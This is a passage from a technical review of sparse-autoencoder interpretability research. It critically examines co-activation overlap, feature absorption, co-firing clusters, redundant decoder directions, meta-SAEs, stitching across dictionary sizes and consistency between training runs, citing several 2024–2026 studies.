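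Effective rank cannot exceed the number of sampled inputs, $N$, because $Z^\top Z$ has at most $N$ nonzero eigenvalues. With 1,000 inputs, the score is at most 1,000, even for a dictionary of 65,536 features. The activation threshold affects effective rank less than it affects connectivity, since weak activations add little to $Z^\top Z$.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that effective rank soon levels off in standard SAEs as they use more features per input, but keeps growing in a matching-pursuit SAE. This growth shows that the matching-pursuit SAE combines its features in more varied ways, which the paper interprets as the discovery of modular structure in the model's representations. However, features that fired rarely and at random would also combine in varied ways, and with scaled columns they would score close to the maximum, so variety alone is not evidence of meaning.

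A comparison of six SAEs on CLIP by Dhimoïla and colleagues helps to settle how to interpret connectivity. Two of the SAEs, apparently the matching-pursuit designs, had the co-activation matrices with the highest effective ranks (762 and 597, against 49 to 107 for the other four) and the lowest connectivity (0.12 and 0.13, against 0.56 to 0.91). These results agree if high connectivity means that few pairs of features ever fire together, as the formula implies. If it meant many combinations, the SAEs with the most varied firing would have the fewest combinations.

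### A better score from a worse detector

Low overlap can mean that a feature has stopped working properly, even though it is supposed to show that features have separate roles. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a common case called feature absorption, the failure that penalties on similar directions reduced. For example, "starts with S" applies every time the word "short" appears, so the two concepts form a hierarchy with "starts with S" as the parent and "short" as the child. An ideal SAE would activate both features on that word, but after absorption only the child feature fires, and it represents both concepts.

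They first produced absorption in a toy model with four perpendicular underlying features in 50 dimensions. One fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, always with a strength of 1. They trained an SAE with four learned features and the standard L1 penalty. When the underlying features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then changed one of the rarer features (the child) so that it still fired on 5% of inputs, but only when the common feature (the parent) also fired. The SAE's learned feature for the parent had the right decoder direction but failed to fire whenever the child was present. Its learned feature for the child had a decoder direction equal to the sum of both underlying directions.

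The table shows what happens to the overlap scores in 1,000 inputs at those rates.

| | Both features correct | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 50 | 0 |
| Only the parent fires | 200 | 200 |
| Only the child fires | 0 | 50 |
| Neither fires | 750 | 750 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.20 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| Probability that the parent fires, given the child | 1 | 0 |
| Effective rank of the pair, scaled columns | 1.80 | 2.00 |
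| Share of the parent's true cases detected | 100% | 80% |

After absorption, the features look more specialised by every measure of overlap because the parent feature now misses a fifth of its cases. Someone using that feature to find every input with the parent concept would do worse with the dictionary that has the better overlap score.

The correct Jaccard overlap of 0.20 is the highest possible for features with these firing rates, although it looks low. Independent features would have an overlap of about 0.04. Phi is also at its maximum for these rates. Only the conditional probability makes the nesting obvious. The parent always fires when the child does, and the child fires on 20% of the parent's inputs.

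Comparing co-firings with the rate-matched null can help detect absorption. After absorption, the parent fires on 20% of inputs and the child on 5%, so we would expect about ten co-firings in 1,000 inputs by chance. Finding none suggests absorption if the child's concept implies the parent's. Without knowing how the concepts are related, we could not tell absorption from ordinary incompatibility, since features for French and German text should also rarely fire together.

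### Why training rewards absorption

An SAE pays a cost for each active feature, and absorption lets it describe the same input with fewer. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simple family of SAEs. Let $\mathbf{u}_1$ and $\mathbf{u}_2$ be the parent and child directions, perpendicular and of length one, and let $\delta$ range from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (complete absorption). The two learned features have these directions:

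| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent feature | $\mathbf{u}_1-\delta\mathbf{u}_2$ | $\mathbf{u}_1$ |
| Child feature | $\mathbf{u}_2$ | $\mathbf{u}_2+\delta\mathbf{u}_1$ |

If the input is $\mathbf{u}_1$ alone, the parent feature activates at 1 and the child feature stays off. If the input is $\mathbf{u}_1+\mathbf{u}_2$, the parent activates at $1-\delta$ and the child at 1, and the reconstruction is

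$$(1-\delta)\mathbf{u}_1+(\mathbf{u}_2+\delta\mathbf{u}_1)=\mathbf{u}_1+\mathbf{u}_2$$

Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every value of $\delta$, but the total activation on the second input is $2-\delta$. At the toy model's rates, the average L1 penalty is $0.20+0.05(2-\delta)$, which falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, where absorption is complete. Since the reconstruction error does not change with $\delta$, training favours a higher $\delta$.

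The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as it absorbs the parent, which overstates how much absorption reduces total activation in many SAEs. If training fixes every decoder direction at length one, as Bricken and colleagues did, the child feature has to activate at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. At $\delta = 1$, the total activation on the second input then falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1. The reduction is smaller, but it still grows as $\delta$ rises to 1, so the conclusion holds.

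An SAE without an L1 penalty has a similar incentive, because keeping one feature off lets another fire. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on 12 underlying features, including one parent and one child, with an average of two active learned features per input, and it showed clear absorption. But at the firing rates they used, an average of 2.14 underlying features were active, so the SAE's budget was slightly too small. As described earlier, a low L0 by itself mixes correlated features, so this example does not show how much absorption would remain with a sufficient budget.

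Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied slightly, the learned parent feature usually still fired alongside the child, but for an input with both concepts at full strength it fired at 0.22 instead of 1. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the learned parent feature turned off completely. Absorption was weaker in another version, where the child sometimes appeared without the parent. There, the parent feature fired at 0.67 when both were present.

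Partial absorption makes overlap scores depend heavily on the activation threshold. In the proof's family of SAEs, the parent activates at 0.2 on shared inputs if $\delta=0.8$. The Jaccard overlap is then 0.20 with a threshold of zero, the same as without absorption. Raising the threshold to 0.5 reduces the overlap to 0, the same as with complete absorption. A researcher couldn't tell from either score that the parent is active but much too weak, and would have to look at the activations themselves.

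Some designs avoid absorption but introduce a different error. *From Flat to Hierarchical* tested several designs on 11 artificial parent concepts, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into their children. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children separate but distorted the relationships among siblings by giving them partly opposing directions. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both parent-child and sibling relationships, as long as the true sibling directions were not too similar.

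### Absorption in language models

Spelling is a convenient test for absorption in real models because every token has a known first letter. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the letter from the model's activations. They compared the probes with the best learned features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, using the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. No SAE's features identified first letters as well as the probes did. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have letter features that were usually right when they fired but missed many cases, while those with a high L0 tended to show the reverse.

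In one SAE on layer 3, the feature for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no false alarms or missed cases. It fired on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature for variants of "short" fired instead. This second feature's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's, but the feature activated about five times as strongly on this token, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

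To check whether the model used this component, the researchers asked the model for the word's first letter and ablated the active features one at a time. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for S. When they removed the S component from that feature's direction before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect. The "short" feature had taken over the S feature's role in the model's answer, though its name doesn't indicate this.

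They then measured the *absorption rate* for each letter:

1. Find the learned feature that best identifies the letter, and add others if they raise the F1 score by more than 0.03. This step allows for harmless splits, such as one feature for capital L and another for lowercase l.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fires.
3. Estimate how much ablating each active feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter.
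4. Count a token as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with lower L0. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it misses partial absorption and cases where several features share the parent feature's role. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has moved the first-letter information to another token. The measure covers only spelling, so rates for more abstract hierarchies could be quite different.

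Absorption would change overlap scores very little. If "short" made up 1% of the S tokens, its feature could have a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.01 with a perfect S feature, and absorption would lower that to zero. The change is negligible for any one word, but if dozens of common words each absorb the S feature, the S feature misses a substantial share of the S tokens. Measuring a feature's recall against a probe detects these misses directly, though only for concepts that researchers can label.

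### Clusters of features that fire together

Absorption removes overlap that ought to exist, but some overlap survives training. Clarke and colleagues studied what this remaining overlap means. They used seven SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 49,152 features, and other SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. For each pair of features, they compared the number of tokens on which both fired with the number expected if they fired independently, $p_ip_j$ times the number of tokens. The observed counts were more spread out than the expected ones. Many pairs fired together much less often than expected, and a smaller number did so more often.

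The researchers then treated the features as points in a network and linked each pair with a strength equal to its Jaccard overlap. Nearly all features had many weak links, so they removed links below a cut-off and raised the cut-off until the largest connected group had at most 200 features. Most features ended up alone, and a small fraction remained in clusters. In Gemma, they had to exclude special tokens such as the one that marks the beginning of a text, because many features fired on it together.

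The links used raw Jaccard scores, not corrected for how often each feature fires. Two very common features could therefore be linked by chance, and a small minority of features did fire on very many tokens. This matters little for rare features, because their chance overlap is close to zero.

To interpret a cluster, they collected text that activated its features and plotted the combinations of activations. One cluster in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. Its central feature is active in every case, and when it fires alone, it strictly means "one of". Three others fire along with it: one for phrases such as "one of five", one for "some of" and one for "all of". When the "some of" and "all of" features are both active, the phrase tends to be "most of". If "some of" is stronger, the phrase is likely to be "many of", and if "all of" is stronger, "almost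 all of". The activations of just a few features thus track a scale of quantity.

Checking which features fire together can show that an apparent duplicate has a separate role. In one cluster in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, seven features each fire on one day of the week. An eighth fires together with the feature for any day when the token lacks a leading space, which distinguishes "Monday" from " Monday". Because it fires most strongly on "Tuesday", someone who looked only at its top examples could mistake it for a duplicate of the Tuesday feature.

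Clarke and colleagues attribute other clusters to ambiguity. In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, five features fire on "how" and distinguish its use in questions ("how did you guys meet?") from its use to express degree ("how difficult this issue is") or manner. When a phrase could belong to a question or a statement, such as "how I train you", several features share the activation. A cluster in Gemma similarly separates the possessives of objects, named people and generic people, with mixed activations for cases in between. Clarke and colleagues suggest that such mixtures might measure a model's uncertainty about what a word means. That is plausible, but the activation could also be divided because the SAE has features for clear cases and none for the intermediate ones.

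The researchers found these examples by searching by eye for clusters that made sense, so the examples don't show how common each kind is. Some clusters were puzzling. For example, one in Gemma fires on the words "two" to "ten" but leaves out the feature for "one", which rarely fires with the others even though its direction is the closest match to a probe for number words. The researchers suspect that absorption may be responsible. If so, training has removed the overlap between this feature and the others. They also stress that most features, including most of those in clusters, still make sense individually.

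### Why overlap falls in larger dictionaries

Clarke and colleagues found that co-firing becomes rarer as an SAE grows, and they regard this as reassuring evidence that wider SAEs have more independent features. Part of the decline would occur whatever the features represent, because the number of features active on each token levels off as the SAE grows, at around 30 in GPT-2 Small. Once it has levelled off, doubling the total number of features makes the average pair fire together only about a quarter as often.

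The comparison with the null is more informative because the expected rate falls too. Pairs that fired together more often than expected also became less common in larger SAEs, and the clusters became smaller. The cluster results should be read with some caution because every SAE had the same limit of 200 features per cluster, so a single cluster could contain a quarter of the smallest dictionary but only 0.4% of the largest.

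Even a real decline in excess overlap is not necessarily an improvement. The researchers suggest that a small SAE might have to combine a "red" feature with a "circle" feature, while a larger one has room for a separate "red circle" feature. The larger SAE would have less overlap only because it had learned a combination as if it were a new concept. Jin and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of composition with their penalty.

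Absorption is another possible cause. Chanin and colleagues found that it increases as SAEs get wider and as L0 falls. In Gemma-2-2B, the clusters of co-firing features shrink under the same two changes, and both studies used SAEs from Gemma Scope. Features may therefore seem to become more independent partly because parent features fail to fire. Separating the explanations would require measuring overlap and recall in the same SAEs and checking whether overlap still falls among features whose recall has not fallen.

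### Duplicates and parts of a meaning

When two features do fire together, what they add to the reconstruction determines whether one could replace both. With activations $z_1$ and $z_2$, their joint contribution is

$$z_1\mathbf{d}_1+z_2\mathbf{d}_2$$

If the two features have the same direction, only their total activation $z_1+z_2$ matters, and a single feature could supply it. If the directions differ but the activations always have the same ratio, a single feature along the combined direction could also replace them. In both cases, high overlap indicates duplication. If the directions differ and the ratio varies, no single feature can produce the same range of vectors, so having both features is useful. The "some of" and "all of" features seem to fit this last case, since the ratio of their activations distinguishes "many of" from "almost all of".

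The firing record alone provides a rougher test. For duplicates that always fire together, the probability that one feature fires given that the other does is near 1 in both directions. For a parent and child, it is near 1 in only one direction. For features that act as parts of a meaning, it is usually not near 1 in either direction, because each also fires without the other.

In an idealised version of the weekday cluster, each day is equally common, a fifth of day names lack a leading space, and day names make up one token in a thousand. The Monday feature and the no-space feature then have a Jaccard overlap of 1/11, or 0.09, which is about 1,100 times what we would expect by chance across all text. Among day names, however, they fire independently, since a fifth of Mondays lack a space, just like a fifth of the other days. We would expect this of two separate attributes of the same word,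 whereas duplicates would remain strongly correlated even among day names. Recomputing overlap within the context that a cluster shares can therefore help to distinguish separate attributes from duplicates.

Training does not reliably remove the less useful kind of overlap, which is between duplicate features. An L1 penalty is the same for one feature at full strength as for two exact duplicates at half strength each, so it does not push training to eliminate the duplicate. It also favours turning off a parent feature when its child is present, although a reader of the dictionary would want both to fire.

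Neither test shows that the language model itself builds meanings from these parts. Clarke and colleagues note that composition may arise only because a small SAE lacks room for finer features. A direct test on the quantity cluster would keep both features active, change only their ratio, and check whether the model continues the text as though "many of" had become "almost all of". The researchers leave the link between co-firing and causal effects to future work.

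## Redundant features that the overlap measures miss

A firing record shows whether two features respond to the same inputs, but not whether they serve the same function on different inputs. Comparing the features' directions as well as their firing gives four cases.

| Decoder directions | Firing | Redundant in direction? | Redundant in firing? | Redundant in effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Shared | Yes | Yes | Yes |
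| Similar | Separate | Yes | No | Partly: similar changes to the output, but on different inputs |
| Dissimilar | Shared | No | Yes | Usually not, unless their activations keep a fixed ratio |
| Dissimilar | Separate | No | No | Usually not, but a feature may still be a combination of several others |

Co-activation overlap detects only the two cases in which features fire together. It misses pairs like the base64 features for letters and digits, which have similar directions but fire on different tokens. Neither co-activation overlap nor comparing directions two at a time detects a feature that combines several others.

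### Why compare decoders rather than encoders?

The largest study of redundant directions is *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, in which Riteng Zhang and Xiaoqian Wang evaluate more than 600 SAEs. They call two features redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine of at least 0.7. Their argument for using decoders, mentioned earlier, rests on what happens when two features share an encoder direction and a threshold. Both then always have the same activation $f$, and together they contribute

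$$f\mathbf{d}_1+f\mathbf{d}_2=f(\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2)$$

When two features have identical encoders, a single feature could write their combined direction, leaving one fewer feature active. Training for sparsity should therefore remove one of them, but the usual loss does not penalize similar decoders.

This argument is weakest for exact duplicates. Merging two features with perpendicular unit-length decoder directions would lower an L1 penalty by 29%, but merging two identical features would not lower it at all. A limit on L0 does favor merging identical features, but not reliably enough to prevent duplicates. In Zhang and Wang's own data, about 30% of the pairs with similar decoders also fire on nearly the same tokens.

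The paper also makes a geometric argument against encoder directions, but it gives little reason to prefer decoder directions. A model's activations cluster around a common average direction, so an encoder that pointed near it would fire on almost everything. The paper finds that encoder directions are nearly perpendicular to the average, with median angles of 88 to 93 degrees, and concludes that they cannot reliably point at concepts. But the decoder directions have median angles of 90 to 94 degrees, and random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would also be close to 90.

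A more direct test compares the decoder directions of features with their meanings. For 95,206 pairs of features from 136 SAEs, a language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and a second model turned each explanation into a vector. Pairs with more similar decoder directions tended to have more similar explanations, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.42, and the correlation was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs. Decoder similarity is therefore only moderately informative about meaning. The explanations describe passages on which the features fire, and the encoder determines when they fire, so it would be useful to repeat the test with encoder similarity.

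### Dominant features

Counting redundant pairs across a whole dictionary gives a feature that almost never fires the same weight as one that is active in every sentence. Zhang and Wang instead group features by *dominance*, the share of the total activation on an input that comes from one feature:

$$\rho_i(\mathbf{x})=\frac{|f_i(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_j |f_j(\mathbf{x})|}$$

If a coffee feature activates at 3 and three other features at 1 each, the coffee feature has a dominance of 0.5 on that input. Averaging over inputs gives the feature's mean dominance.

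Activation is very unevenly distributed across features. In the median SAE, the ten features that fire most often account for 7.8% of the activation on an input, although they make up at most 0.25% of any dictionary in the study. In some SAEs they account for more than 30%.

An unweighted average can therefore hide a problem in the features that matter most. Suppose 100 features in a dictionary of 10,000 have an interpretability score of 0.5 and the rest score 0.9. The unweighted average is 0.896. If those 100 features supply 30% of the activation, the average weighted by dominance is 0.78.

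Dominance is still an imperfect measure of importance. It leaves out the lengths of the decoder directions, so it can misstate each feature's contribution in SAEs whose directions differ in length. A feature with a large activation may also have little effect on the model's output.

To find where redundancy is concentrated, the researchers divided each dictionary into quarters by mean dominance and linked every pair of features with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They then scored each quarter by dividing its share of the link ends by its share of the active features, so a score above 1 means the quarter has more links than its size would predict. The most dominant quarter had a median score of 1.64 (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 1.74) and scored above 1 in 71.5% of the SAEs.

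Links of this kind are uncommon overall. Depending on the SAE design, between 0.2% and 3.8% of the features in the most dominant quarter had a redundant partner, but among an SAE's ten most dominant features, between 21% and 40% had a partner in that quarter. Anyone who traces a model's behaviour through its most active features is therefore much more likely to encounter redundancy than the dictionary-wide rate suggests.

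Some SAEs show the opposite pattern. One JumpReLU SAE for GPT-2 Small had over a million redundant pairs, very few of them in the dominant quarter. The result also depends on how rare features are treated. The researchers excluded features that never fired in a sample of about 12,000 tokens, but a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens would usually look dead in a sample that small. A related analysis counted only pairs within the same quarter. In that analysis, the dominant quarter had the most redundant pairs in 72–83% of SAEs after the researchers removed dead features from the least dominant quarter, but in only 45–67% without this step.

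The paper suggests that dead features are similar because their directions have stayed near their random starting points. That can't be the whole explanation, because random directions in these spaces almost never have a cosine above about 0.25. Training must have pushed those directions together.

### Are dominant features harder to interpret?

Zhang and Wang also propose a version of the automated interpretability score called Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME). It samples 20 features from each dominance quarter, using only features that fired in at least 80 passages. A language model writes a short explanation of each feature from its 20 strongest passages. The judge then uses only the explanation to rank three other passages, which activate the feature strongly, moderately and weakly. The score is the share of rankings that are entirely correct, so guessing would give about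 17%.

The most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average and the other three quarters 64.1%. The difference is small but statistically clear, and it appears in 65.2% of the SAEs. The difference varies considerably with the SAE's design.

| Design | Score of dominant quarter (%) | Difference from the rest (points) | Median L0 as a share of the model's dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | −5.9 | 5% |
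| Top-k | 59.2 | −5.1 | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | −4.0 | 5% |
| P-anneal | 67.1 | −3.2 | 21% |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5 | −1.1 | 33% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | +1.1 | 53% |
| Gated | 60.8 | +1.7 | 127% |

P-anneal changes the form of its sparsity penalty during training, and gated SAEs decide separately whether a feature fires and how strongly. The two exceptions, gated and JumpReLU, are also the least sparse designs. The typical gated SAE here activates more features than the model has dimensions, so no feature can have much dominance. The researchers suspect that this is due to poorly chosen training settings rather than the designs themselves. On artificial data, where they controlled sparsity directly, JumpReLU shows the largest deficit of any design.

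The deficit was still about two points when the researchers compared dominant features with others that fire equally often, and longer explanations did not remove it. On six SAEs, they also varied which language models wrote and judged the explanations. The average deficit appeared with all four combinations but ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points, so its size depends heavily on the models used.

A more serious doubt concerns what DAME measures. On two SAEs with deficits of about 10 and 12 points, the deficit disappeared when the researchers used a standard test, in which the judge only has to recognise whether a feature fires. They conclude that the standard test misses the problem, but dominant features may be just as easy to recognise as other features and only harder to rank by strength. A feature with one clear meaning could vary in strength for reasons that a 15-word explanation leaves out.

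Tests on artificial data need no judge because the concepts are known, but the results are mixed. When a dominant feature fires, its best-matching concept is present slightly less reliably than for other features (about 0.09 versus 0.11, where 1 means always and 0 means no more often than chance). But dominant features correlate better with their best-matching concept, at 0.45 versus 0.27. The researchers give more weight to the reliability measure, because correlation is also lower when a feature covers only part of a concept.

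The main study covers models with at most 2.7 billion parameters. In further tests on three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, only 42–50% of SAEs showed the deficit, about the share expected if dominance made no difference. On Gemma-2-9B, 75% did. The paper did not repeat the redundancy analysis on these larger models. Its evidence is therefore stronger for redundancy among dominant features in small models than for a general loss of interpretability.

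### One direction, separate contexts

The dominant quarter's redundant pairs also tend to have less similar encoders than other redundant pairs, with an average cosine of 0.43 compared with 0.66. Zhang and Wang call the extreme case *feature sharding*, in which two features write nearly the same direction but fire in separate contexts. For example, an SAE might have one feature for colour in descriptions of clothing and another for colour in descriptions of cars, but no general colour feature. Only one of the two fires at a time, so L0 stays low, and neither is dead, so standard statistics look normal.

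One detailed example is a pair of features from a top-k SAE with 65,536 features, trained on Pythia-160M. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". The cosine similarity is 0.74 between their decoder directions and 0.21 between their encoder directions. In a sample of Wikipedia text, the article feature fired on 316 tokens and the possessive feature on 57, but they fired together on only seven. Their Jaccard overlap is therefore 7/366, or 0.019.

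The two features rarely fire together, but they do so more often than chance would predict. The sample contained at most 24,576 tokens, and in a sample of that size two independent features with the same firing rates would both fire on only about one token. The features therefore appear to be related, although an overlap this low would normally suggest otherwise.

To compare the effects of the article feature and the possessive feature, the researchers wrote 20 prompts that a noun could follow, such as "Her stated", and kept the 18 on which neither feature was active at the last token. They separately added each feature's decoder direction, scaled to the same length, to the model's activations at that token and measured the change in the model's score for "aim" as the next word. The score rose by an average of 0.56 for the article feature and 0.61 for the possessive feature. Across the 18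 prompts, the two sets of changes had a cosine of 0.943. Two control features with dissimilar directions raised the score by 0.47 less.

The 0.943 covers only one word, which the researchers chose after some exploration, so it doesn't show that the two features have nearly the same effect on the model's full output. Some similarity was also to be expected, because adding two similar vectors to the same activations should change the output in similar ways. The experiment adds evidence that the remaining difference between the directions matters little for this word.

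Whether the pair is redundant depends on what the dictionary is used for. Deleting either feature would lose information, because the other rarely fires in its place. Merging them into a direction halfway between the two, which has a cosine of 0.93 with each, would leave an error equal to 36% of each feature's contribution, and the merged feature would no longer distinguish articles from possessives. But someone who wants to know what makes the model predict a noun has to find both features and add up their effects, because looking at either one alone would suggest that the prediction depends on a particular kind of determiner.

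The two features could also be children of a missing parent feature. Each direction might contain a shared component for "a noun phrase has begun" and a component of its own. If the shared component is about 1.7 times as long as each separate one, the directions have a cosine of 0.74. Three features, one for the shared component and one for each kind of determiner, could represent the same information without repetition, but two of them would have to fire on every determiner. Pressure for sparsity discourages this, just as it does in absorption. On this interpretation the two features are usefully specialised, and they duplicate only the component that a general feature should have represented.

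The researchers sorted pairs of features by how much of each feature's firing the other shares, to see how often features with similar directions fire separately. The comparison pairs have decoder cosines below 0.3 and similar numbers of firings.

| Firing pattern | Definition | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 | Comparison pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Jaccard at most 0.1, and each feature shares at most 20% of its firings | 21.5% | 80.0% |
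| Nested | One feature shares at least 80% of its firings, the other at most 60% | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Near-duplicate | Both features share at least 80% of their firings | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Partial overlap | Everything else | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Features with similar directions are much more likely to fire together than other features, but 21.5% of these similar pairs fire separately, and a search for redundancy based on overlap would miss them. Few of them may be true shards. In another set of SAEs, only about 3% of the redundant pairs qualified as shards when the researchers also required clearly different encoders.

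They also asked a language model to examine the contexts of the pairs that fired separately. It consistently described 15.8% of them as distinct subclasses of one concept, against 3.3% of comparison pairs, but it lacked enough evidence for about half of the pairs. In one pair it identified, one feature fires on "they" and the other on "he" or "she", with a decoder cosine of 0.76 and no overlap. Most readers would probably find that split between plural and singular useful.

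### Combinations of other features

Pairwise comparisons also miss the composed features described earlier, such as one for "red circle". In an example from Leask and colleagues, every input is one of three shapes in one of three colours. A small SAE learns six basic features and uses two per input. A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations and use only one feature per input, even though the six basic features could express all nine.

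If the six basic directions are perpendicular and each combination lies halfway between its colour and its shape, two combinations have a cosine of 0.5 when they share a colour or shape and 0 when they share neither. Every pair is therefore below the 0.7 threshold. Every pair also has a Jaccard overlap of zero, because only one feature fires on each input. The nine features look distinct and perfectly specialised by both measures. With ten colours and ten shapes, there would be 100 combination features in place of 20 features for the separate colours and shapes.

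A *meta-SAE*, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions, can detect this kind of redundancy because it looks at the whole dictionary at once. Leask and colleagues developed the BatchTopK design so that their meta-SAE could rebuild each direction from about four others in a much smaller dictionary, with the number free to vary. In one example, a feature for Einstein breaks down into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. If the feature's direction consisted of three equal, perpendicular parts, its cosine with each would be 0.58, so the 0.7 threshold would miss all three relationships.

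A feature that a meta-SAE can partly rebuild may still be useful. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so what distinguishes Einstein from Planck must be the proportions of the parts or something the meta-SAE fails to rebuild. A model that stores facts about Einstein may also need a representation specifically of him. The decomposition shows that the feature's direction shares components with others, but not that the dictionary would be better without it.

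### Training against decomposability

In April 2026, Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turned this diagnosis into a training method. He trains an SAE and a meta-SAE together, and penalises the SAE for each decoder direction that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild:

$$p_i=\exp\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i-\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of direction $i$, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. A perfect reconstruction gives a penalty of 1. The SAE trains for ten steps with the meta-SAE held fixed, which pushes each direction away from its reconstruction. The meta-SAE then trains for five steps on the new directions. Unlike an orthogonality penalty on pairs of directions, this penalty can act on a feature that combines several others.

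The main experiment used layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, an SAE with 20,480 features and a meta-SAE with 1,800. Levinson chose the penalty's strength, λ, mainly by the average absolute phi coefficient across all pairs of features, compared with an ordinary SAE. These are the results with σ² = 1:

| λ | Change in average absolute phi | Change in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.8% | +3.5% |
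| 0.3 | −7.5% | +9.3% |
| 1.0 | +2.8% | +19.6% |

With λ at 0.3, an automated interpretability score also rose, from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, but only 51.6% of features scored higher than their closest match in the ordinary SAE.

The 7.5% reduction in phi depends on which ordinary SAE is used as the baseline. The one used had an average phi of 0.00227, but four other ordinary SAEs averaged about 0.00215, with little variation between them. Measured against those four, the reduction would be about 2%. Levinson takes the small variation as evidence that the improvement isn't due to chance, but doesn't explain why the baseline is so much higher than all four.

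He rules out dead features as an explanation for the results, because the jointly trained SAE has none, and better reconstruction, because reconstruction got worse. Training the two SAEs together without the penalty had no systematic effect, so the penalty seems to be responsible. The strongest penalty raised phi in the table, although he writes that the effect grows steadily with λ.

Levinson's argument about firing rates is weaker. He reasons that phi already corrects for how often each feature fires, so changes in firing rates can't move the average. That is true of phi's expected value for independent features, but not of its absolute value for features that fire together less often than chance. Two rare features that never fire together have a phi of about $-\sqrt{p_ip_j}$, where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are their firing rates. With 64 of 20,480 features active per token, two such features with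 average firing rates would have an absolute phi of 0.0031, which is more than the average he reports. Since about three-quarters of all pairs have a negative phi, the average depends partly on how evenly firing is spread across the dictionary. Levinson reports that the two SAEs have comparable distributions of firing rates, but a difference of a few percent needs a more exact check.

The last alternative is that features became narrower without becoming simpler. He argues against this by describing features that seem to have split by meaning. In the ordinary SAE, one feature fires on "too" in both "too hot" and "me too", whereas the jointly trained SAE has a feature for each sense. In a less fully trained pair of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, a feature for "cookies" split into one for baking and two for web browsers.

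These splits are less clean than the descriptions suggest. If two new features never fire on the same token, the squares of their phi coefficients with the old feature can't add up to more than 1. The two "too" features have coefficients of 0.71 and 0.80, whose squares add up to 1.14. For the baking feature and one of the browser features, the sum is 1.31. The features in each pair must therefore fire together on some tokens. The examples and the average interpretability score suggest that the new features tend towards separate senses, but neither shows that they are indivisible.

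### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Comparing separate SAEs offers another way to test whether a feature adds anything. In a method called *stitching*, Leask and colleagues take a feature from a large SAE, add it to a smaller one, and check whether the reconstruction improves. Suppose the small SAE leaves an error $\mathbf{r}$ on some input, and the new feature adds $z\mathbf{d}$, where $\mathbf{d}$ has length one. The squared error then changes by

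$$z^2-2z\,(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d})$$

The reconstruction improves only if $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ is greater than $z/2$, meaning more than half of what the feature adds was missing. If the small SAE already represented most of it, the stitched SAE represents the same information twice and the error rises. Stitching therefore tests redundancy more directly than similarity of direction does, because it also depends on both SAEs' activations.

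The researchers used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma-2-2B. When they added features from the SAE with 1,536 features to the one with 768, those whose cosine similarity to every existing feature was below 0.7 tended to improve reconstruction, and more similar ones tended to worsen it. Testing every combination of features would take too long, so they used cosine similarity instead to separate new features from overlapping ones. They set the cut-off at 0.7 for the GPT-2 SAEs but 0.4 for the Gemma ones. A single threshold across many models, like Zhang and Wang's, may therefore correspond to different amounts of redundancy in each.

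Leask and colleagues found that larger SAEs contain some features that smaller ones lack. Other features are finer versions of one in a smaller SAE, and some resemble several smaller-SAE features at once, as a "blue square" feature would resemble both "blue" and "square". Increasing the dictionary size therefore adds new information, but also repeats old information in more specialised features. They conclude that no single size is likely to give the correct set of features for every purpose, and recommend trying several sizes for a given task.

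### Comparing training runs

Separate training runs can give different dictionaries, as in Nelson and colleagues' experiments, even if the runs differ only in the *seed*, the number that generates the random starting weights. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose in which the overlap between runs was as low as 30%. They propose a standard measure of agreement that pairs every feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averages the absolute cosines:

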